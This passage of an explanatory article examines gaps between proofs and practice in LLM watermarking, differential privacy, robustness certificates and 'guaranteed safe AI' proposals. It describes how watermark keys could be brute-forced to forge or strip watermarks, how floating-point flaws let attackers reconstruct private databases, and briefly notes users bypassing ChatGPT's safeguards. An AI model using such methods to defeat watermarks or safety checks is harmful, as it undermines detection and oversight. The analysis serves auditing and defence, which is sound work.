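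Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) used a shortcut that creates a less obvious dependence. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, they studied watermarks that a model adds to existing text by rewording it. Their version of the tournament gets new scores for each round by adding the round number to the token's number in the vocabulary. Token 500 therefore has the same score in round two as token 501 had in round one, although they considered the scores effectively independent.

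If two tokens with adjacent numbers compete and the model gives one of them a probability of 90%, that token's probability averaged over keys is 91.8% after two rounds with this shortcut. Most competing tokens are far apart in the vocabulary, so the overall effect is probably small. But single digits usually have adjacent token numbers, so the effect could matter in arithmetic. Fernandez and colleagues did not measure it, and there is no sign that Google's own software uses the shortcut.

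vLLM's watermark uses Philox4x32-10, a fast pseudorandom generator, with a 64-bit key. Guo and colleagues point out that Philox is a statistical generator, not a cryptographic one, so the cryptographic assumption behind the guarantee has less support. No one has reported that this distorts the text, and a generator can give every token its correct probability without being secure.

The larger concern is that an attacker might find the key and use it to forge or remove the watermark. An attacker testing a billion keys per second on each of 10,000 chips could try every 64-bit key in about three weeks. No one has reported such an attack on vLLM. Guo and colleagues used 32-bit keys in their experiments and warn that an exhaustive search could recover one from a single response. For real use, they recommend a cryptographic function with a key of at least 128 bits.

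### Which contexts the software remembers

The single-response guarantee requires the sampler to store every context it has used in the response. Google's software for developers checks only a fixed number of preceding tokens. If that limit were 1,000, a table heading that recurred every 1,500 tokens would produce the same keyed numbers each time. Responses shorter than the limit avoid this problem. Long reports and code are more likely to have it, but there are no published measurements.

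Samplers also differ in whether the keyed context includes the prompt. In Dathathri and colleagues' algorithm, the context for the first token of a response is the last four tokens of the prompt. A detector given only the response therefore cannot reconstruct the contexts of the first four response tokens, so a little evidence is lost. vLLM's default uses only tokens from the response and fills the empty places with padding.

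Conversations raise a more serious problem, because the prompt for each new response contains the model's earlier ones. The proof fixes the prompt and averages over keys, which is valid only if the prompt doesn't depend on the key, but from the second turn on it does. For example, a user might ask the model to reword a response containing "today is cold and gray". If the new text reaches "today is cold and" again, the keyed numbers favour "gray" again. A history that covers only one response does not prevent this. Rewrites may therefore stay closer to the original than they would without a watermark. This follows from how the method works, but the size of the effect is unknown.

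vLLM has an option that should help. In its "all" mode, the sampler skips the watermark whenever the keyed context overlaps the prompt or occurs in it, and that includes earlier turns of the conversation. Guo and colleagues tested the mode for another purpose, to see whether it keeps ten responses to the same prompt independent. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Ten identical responses, no watermark → "all" mode | Majority answer correct | AUROC of the vote share |
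|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% → 36% | 57.1% → 57.2% | 83% → 83% |
| Trivia, reasoning first | 2% → 20% | 63.5% → 60.2% | 87% → 78% |
| Trivia, JSON | 0% → 91% | 59.3% → 54.2% | 85% → 52% |
| Mathematics, reasoning first | 0% → 1% | 92.8% → 92.8% | 89% → 87% |
| Mathematics, JSON | 0% → 3% | 92.8% → 88.7% | 91% → 85% |

The mode fully fixes the problem in short answers. The contexts of the first four tokens overlap the prompt, so the sampler draws those tokens with ordinary randomness. Many trivia answers are hardly longer than four tokens, so these answers carry almost no watermark. In JSON, the label before the answer gives the responses the same context again, so the mode helps little. With Ministral-3-8B, 59% of the trivia requests in JSON still produced ten identical answers.

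Longer responses lose little evidence. With a simplified version of the mode, which leaves only the first four tokens unwatermarked, the detection rate for Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics answers in JSON was 51.4%, compared with 51.6% by default. Some short texts lost more. For example, the rate for Ministral-3-8B's trivia answers with reasoning fell from 63.2% to 55.8%.

### Speculative decoding

Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The software keeps each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely each model considers it to be. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave less probability than the large model did. With ordinary randomness, the final text has exactly the large model's distribution.

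The single-token proof covers one draw with one fresh keyed number, but speculative decoding may need a second draw. Suppose the large model gives "gray", "overcast" and "windy" their usual probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the small model that drafts the words gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. The software keeps a drafted "gray" 62.5% of the time, which lowers its probability from 80% to 50%, and always keeps the other two words. In the remaining 30% of cases, it should replace "gray" with "overcast" two thirds of the time and "windy" one third.

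A programmer might reuse the same keyed number to draw the replacement. With inverse transform sampling, the small model drafted "gray" because that number was below 0.8. In the second draw, any number below ⅔ gives "overcast". Five sixths of the numbers below 0.8 are also below ⅔, so the replacement is "overcast" five sixths of the time instead of two thirds. Averaged over keys, the probability of "overcast" is then 35% instead of 30%, and that of "windy" is 15% instead of 20%, so even the weakest form of the guarantee fails.

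The two-key method of Sander and colleagues avoids this by using one key for drafts and the other for replacements. The share of text generated with each key depends on how often the software accepts drafts, which varies with the subject and the pair of models. The detector has to either estimate these shares or give both keys equal weight.

Dathathri and colleagues offer one method that keeps the watermark as easy to detect as before but may slow the model down, and a fast method that keeps the speed but may make detection harder. They tested the fast method with Gemma 7B-IT as the large model and Gemma 2B-IT drafting three tokens at a time, and found that the share of accepted drafts was very similar with and without the watermark. The proof that speed is unaffected requires the single-token guarantee, so a provider that gives up this guarantee for easier detection can no longer count on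 the full speed.

### False positive rates under a single key

Some detectors also come with a mathematical guarantee about false positives. For Gumbel-max sampling, the detector adds up −ln(1 − u) over the tokens of a text, where u is a token's keyed number. In text written without the key, each term should behave like an independent random number with an average of 1, and the total then follows a gamma distribution. The provider can use this distribution to calculate a threshold that flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. Sander and colleagues describe the resulting false positive rate as exact.

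Repeated phrases break the assumption that the terms are independent. The same four tokens followed by the same fifth always produce the same term, so the detector counts the same evidence several times when a text repeats itself. Suppose a person writes a 20-token sentence ten times. The detector treats the text as 200 independent terms, but only about 20 are independent. The average total stays the same, but its typical variation is about three times as large as it would be with 200 independent terms. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag such texts about 21% of the time.

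Fernandez and colleagues therefore score each context only once, a correction Pierre Fernandez had already used with other co-authors in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). The detector has to skip repeated contexts even if the sampler already skips them when generating text, because the people at risk of a false accusation did not use the sampler.

Even then, the rate is exact only on average over keys. Under one key, every common phrase has a fixed score, and if many of them happen to score high, ordinary human text does too. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a green-list watermark for which the share of green tokens in human text is 50.5% instead of 50%. The error hardly matters in a short text, but it accumulates as the text gets longer. By the normal approximation, a nominal rate of 1% becomes:

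| Scored tokens | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 80% |

To avoid such keys, Fernandez and colleagues tested 50 candidates on 100 unwatermarked texts each and kept the one whose results best fitted the theory. This step probably did little, because the candidates' average p-values typically varied by only 0.03 to 0.04 (a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a score at least as high). With 100 texts, chance would produce a variation of about 0.03 even if all keys were equally good. Their check of the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents is much stronger evidence, although it covers only one style of writing.

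Choosing a key this way also violates the distortion-free guarantee's assumption that the key is drawn at random. Selecting from 50 candidates can make any unlucky property of the key at most 50 times as likely. The effect on the text is probably negligible, since the test was unrelated to how the watermarked model writes.

Guo and colleagues ran detectors with a nominal false positive rate of 1% on unwatermarked answers by Qwen2.5-7B to school mathematics problems. The actual rate ranged from 0.28% to 6.68%, depending on the key, the format and the watermark. The answers follow the same templates and so contain the same keyed contexts, which shifts all their scores in the same direction. SOLO's rate stayed between 0.42% and 1.10% in this test, but across more models and tasks it reached 6.83% for one key.

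A provider can set the threshold from real texts instead of the formula. Dathathri and colleagues did this with human answers to 10,000 questions, choosing the score that only 1% of the answers exceeded. A threshold set this way accounts for the key's effect on that kind of text, but not on other kinds. Guo and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task and key, and acknowledge that a provider may not have the data to do so. People who often write in a standard format, such as laboratory reports or form letters, are most at risk. If the provider's key happens to give high scores to the format's stock phrases, every document they write has a higher risk of a false accusation until the provider changes the key.

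## The same gaps in other AI safety tools with proofs

Some other AI safety tools that rest on proofs have failed in similar ways. The best-documented example is differential privacy, which limits what published statistics or a trained model can reveal about any one person.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private program M adds random noise to its results. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. For every set S of possible results, the program must satisfy

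P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

The probabilities come from the program's own noise. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure that can be zero.

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient changes the count by at most 1. If the hospital adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε, the guarantee holds with δ = 0. With ε = 0.1, the published number is typically off by about 10, and including a given patient's record makes any result at most 10.5% more likely.

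Differential privacy also has composition theorems, which state how the guarantee weakens over many uses. In the simplest one, the values of ε add up. Ten statistics at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 1, so the results can be up to 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. A hundred give a total of 10, which allows a factor of 22,000 and leaves little privacy. An operator can therefore set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering queries once it is reached.

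The usual watermark guarantees include nothing as useful. The nearest equivalent is Guo and colleagues' bound, which limits how much several responses can differ from independent ones to the probability of a key collision. When ten responses to one prompt share a key and keep separate histories, a collision is certain, so the bound is 1 and sets no limit.

Composition also requires fresh noise for every statistic. If the hospital published a second count that left out one patient but used the same noise, the difference between the two counts would reveal whether that patient has diabetes. A watermark with one fixed key reuses its random numbers in much the same way.

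### Rounding errors in the noise

The textbook method for Laplace noise takes a random number U between 0 and 1, computes its logarithm, multiplies by the scale, and picks a random sign. Because the computer has limited precision, the noise can equal only some of the numbers the computer can store. When the noise is added to the true count, the values that can result depend on that count. A published value may be possible if the true count is 100 but not if it is 101, so anyone who sees it can rule out 101.

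*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives a simpler example of the same problem. If the noise added to a count is always even, the published count is odd exactly when the true count is odd, however large the noise is.

All four general-purpose privacy systems publicly available at the time had the flaw. With ε set to one millionth, the noise typically changes a count by about a million, and one answer should shift the odds between two neighbouring databases by at most 0.0001%. In practice, a single answer ruled out one of the two databases almost 40% of the time.

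Mironov used this to attack PINQ, one of the four systems. He queried how many records began with each possible character, ruled out the impossible counts, and then extended the prefixes that occurred. The attack recovered a database of about 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total nominal privacy loss below one millionth. Composition could not correct this total, because it only adds up the nominal privacy loss of each query, and every one of those values was wrong.

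Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't fix the flaw, because two true values that differ by less than the rounding step then have no possible results in common. Mironov's fix instead rounds the sum, to steps about as large as the noise, and its proof accounts for the computer's rounding. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* avoids the problem by using noise that takes only whole-number values. Nine years after Mironov described the flaw, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) could still exploit it in Gaussian noise, including in privately trained deep learning models, as they showed in *Are We There Yet?*.

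### A training method with too little noise

Some errors are much simpler than rounding. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (*Debugging Differential Privacy*, 2022) audited a training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers claimed ε = 0.21, about 30 times lower than in earlier work, for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy.

If ε is 0.21, the definition implies that any test for whether a particular example was in the training data can flag models trained with that example at most about 1.23 times as often as models trained without it (ignoring δ, which was 0.00001). The audit checked whether this limit held. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus one deliberately mislabelled image. They flagged a model if its loss on that image, a measure of its error, was below a threshold they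 had chosen in advance.

The test flagged 4,922 models trained with the image and 174 trained without it, a ratio of about 28. With an allowance for chance, these counts implied that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The code had divided by the batch size one time too many, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096. The developers confirmed the mistake. With the right amount of noise, the model was significantly less accurate, so much of the apparent advance probably came from the missing noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy projects with very similar mistakes. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

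### Batches that are not independent

The standard method for private training is DP-SGD. At each step, the program takes a batch of training examples, limits the influence of each one, and adds noise to their combined effect on the model. The usual privacy analysis assumes that the program selects examples at random for each batch, independently of one another and of earlier batches. Most software instead shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches, which is easier with large datasets.

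Whether examples are shuffled into 10,000 batches or chosen independently for each batch, an example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in any particular batch. But shuffling makes the batches depend on each other, because each example must be in exactly one. With independent choices, an example has a 37% chance of being in none. Fixed batch sizes also mean that the results from other batches can help an observer work out which batch contains a given example.

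In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared independent and shuffled batches over 10,000 steps, with δ at one millionth and a noise setting of 0.5. They found that ε is below 1.96 for independent batches but above 10.994 for shuffled ones. An ε of 1.96 allows a result to be about 7 times more likely with a person's record than without it, while an ε of 10.994 allows about 60,000 times. Shuffling gave almost no more privacy than processing the data in a fixed order, for which ε is about 10.997.

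These figures describe a worst case, in which the observer sees every noisy update and the computation is designed to leak. They refute the reported guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary trained models leak this much.

Chua and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper that introduced the method acknowledged this mismatch. It said that real programs shuffle the data, but that it assumed independent choices "for ease of analysis". *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) showed that the gap remains when training goes through the data several times. It also introduced a practical way to draw independent batches at scale, so that the code can match the proof. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still shuffle the data for efficiency.

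This case is the closest to the watermark problem. Each batch has the right distribution on its own, as each watermarked response does, and the error is treating the batches as independent.

Software can miscount the uses even when the composition theorem is sound. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. One program for generating synthetic data ran two noisy computations on the same column but counted only one toward the privacy budget, so the true ε could be twice the reported value. Another could reduce its noise to zero under certain settings. The audit found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and Google's clustering tool, but that result covers only the data and the parts of the code that the auditors tried.

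### Robustness certificates for a single input

An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that people do not notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a fixed distance R of one specific image. That label may still be wrong, and each new image needs its own certificate.

For a linear classifier, which chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, the radius is the distance from the input x to the boundary between the labels:

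R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), this gives 7/5, or 1.4.

Rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large, and an attacker can then search for a misclassified input between the true radius and the computed one. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) succeeded in more than 50% of such attacks on random linear classifiers and up to 15% on a neural network that reads digits. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when they measured distances strictly instead of with ordinary rounded arithmetic. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius is unreliable because the size of the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper bound through every step.

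Exact arithmetic in the certifier is not enough either, because the network itself runs with rounded numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that computes exactly and has a machine-checked proof. For three ordinary image classifiers, one search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A second search checked test images at the radii people normally use (0.141 to 0.3) and found none.

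Murray then modified the digit classifier so that it added a million to certain internal values and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost perfectly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number rounds away much of the detail in the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. For a similarly modified classifier of colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

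The order in which a computer adds numbers can also matter. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect details such as this order and behave differently on some machines as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These attacks mainly matter to someone who gets a model from an untrusted supplier. Murray's results suggest that certificates for ordinary models hold in practice. Murray also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding and rejects all the false certificates the searches found.

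### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about the behaviour of entire AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

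For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model might contain the equations for the current in each line and a range for electricity demand. The specification might forbid overloading any line, and the verifier would check each plan before the AI carried it out. If a heatwave pushed demand outside the assumed range, the proof would no longer apply.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though bridge builders also rely on inspections and generous safety margins.

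Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proofs for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the physical landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said of the proposal that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly.

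Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% per step, a system that is provably safe in the model for 1,000 steps is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999^1000, or 37%. Like a composition theorem, this shows how the guarantee weakens with use. It also shows how accurate the model has to be, but nobody knows how to establish such an error rate for a complicated environment.

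Their second reply is that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model only has to be accurate enough for one plan, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every way the system could cause harm.

The third is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it lets outsiders check the assumptions, but they can still be wrong.

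Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, gave a more practical defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (early 2025). Ammann argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge.

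Ammann also says the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Both sides think proofs about software are valuable, and neither expects a proof that a chatbot is harmless. They disagree about physical systems and about how soon AI can help people write good world models.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but describes formally verified world models as hard to build. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on guaranteed safety, which Dalrymple directed before Ammann took over. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems because general-purpose AI had advanced faster than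 expected. It now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. Even the critics expect proofs to work in cybersecurity, though ARIA does not present the change as a concession to them.

AI has already made proofs easier to produce. Murray wrote the machine-checked proofs for the new robustness certifier with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. People still have to check that a theorem states the property they want proved.

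That may be harder for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations of ordinary instructions into formal rules are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such rules can give false assurance. Monitoring agents as they act is the only approach in the survey with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the whole task.

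Several results from 2026 also set limits in principle on verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system, however much computing power it has, fails on some cases that contain too much information for it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used a proof in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Such theorems rule out a verifier that approves every safe system, but guaranteed safe AI only needs one that approves many safe systems and rejects all others, which the theorems still allow.

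### Five questions for any provable claim

The same five questions apply to all these tools. The watermark column is for a scheme with one fixed key and a context history that covers one response.

| Question | Text watermark | Differentially private training | Robustness certificate | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the guarantee average over? | Possible keys | Noise and choice of batches, for every pair of neighbouring datasets | Usually nothing: it covers every input within the radius | Uncertainty in the world model |
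| How many uses does it cover? | One response | Any number, if someone adds up the costs | One input | A stated period or number of steps |
| What is the baseline? | The model's output after temperature and truncation | The same training without one person's record | The original label, right or wrong | The written safety specification |
| Which component is idealised? | The pseudorandom function | Exact noise and independent batches | Exact arithmetic | The world model |
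| How can someone check the running system? | Repeat one prompt and compare the answers with unwatermarked ones | Train with and without one example and try to tell the models apart | Search for a misclassified input within the radius | Compare predictions with observations |

The checks in the last row can refute a guarantee, but passing them does not prove it. They also need to run on the software people use. For example, an audit of DP-SGD with independently sampled batches would not test the privacy of a product that shuffles its data instead.

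### Where the comparison with watermarks is weak

In most of the privacy and robustness cases, the software did not meet its stated guarantee. But a watermark with a context history can meet its single-response guarantee and still produce ten identical answers. The problem is that applications rely on a stronger guarantee than the provider gave.

The guarantees also differ in how much error they tolerate. Differential privacy and robustness certificates must withstand an attacker who looks for the worst case, so an error in the last digit of a number can break them. A watermark's guarantee concerns averages, and an error of that size would not noticeably change the text. The harm also differs, because a hospital cannot take back leaked medical records, while a provider can change its sampler and give varied answers the next day.

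These cases also say little about how often proofs fail in practice. Researchers went looking for errors and published the ones they found.

A narrow proof can still rule out real failures. Ammann's examples include seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, and a US military research programme that showed formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs. The proofs for the Mars lander's software could not prevent a short circuit, but a software bug can also destroy a spacecraft. Similarly, the single-response guarantee rules out a loss of average quality from the watermark.

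A precise guarantee is also easier to refute than a vague promise to protect privacy, which includes no number to test. Tramèr and colleagues could show that the training method leaked more than its claimed ε allowed because its developers had stated that ε and published their code. The developers then knew how much noise to add to make the claim true.
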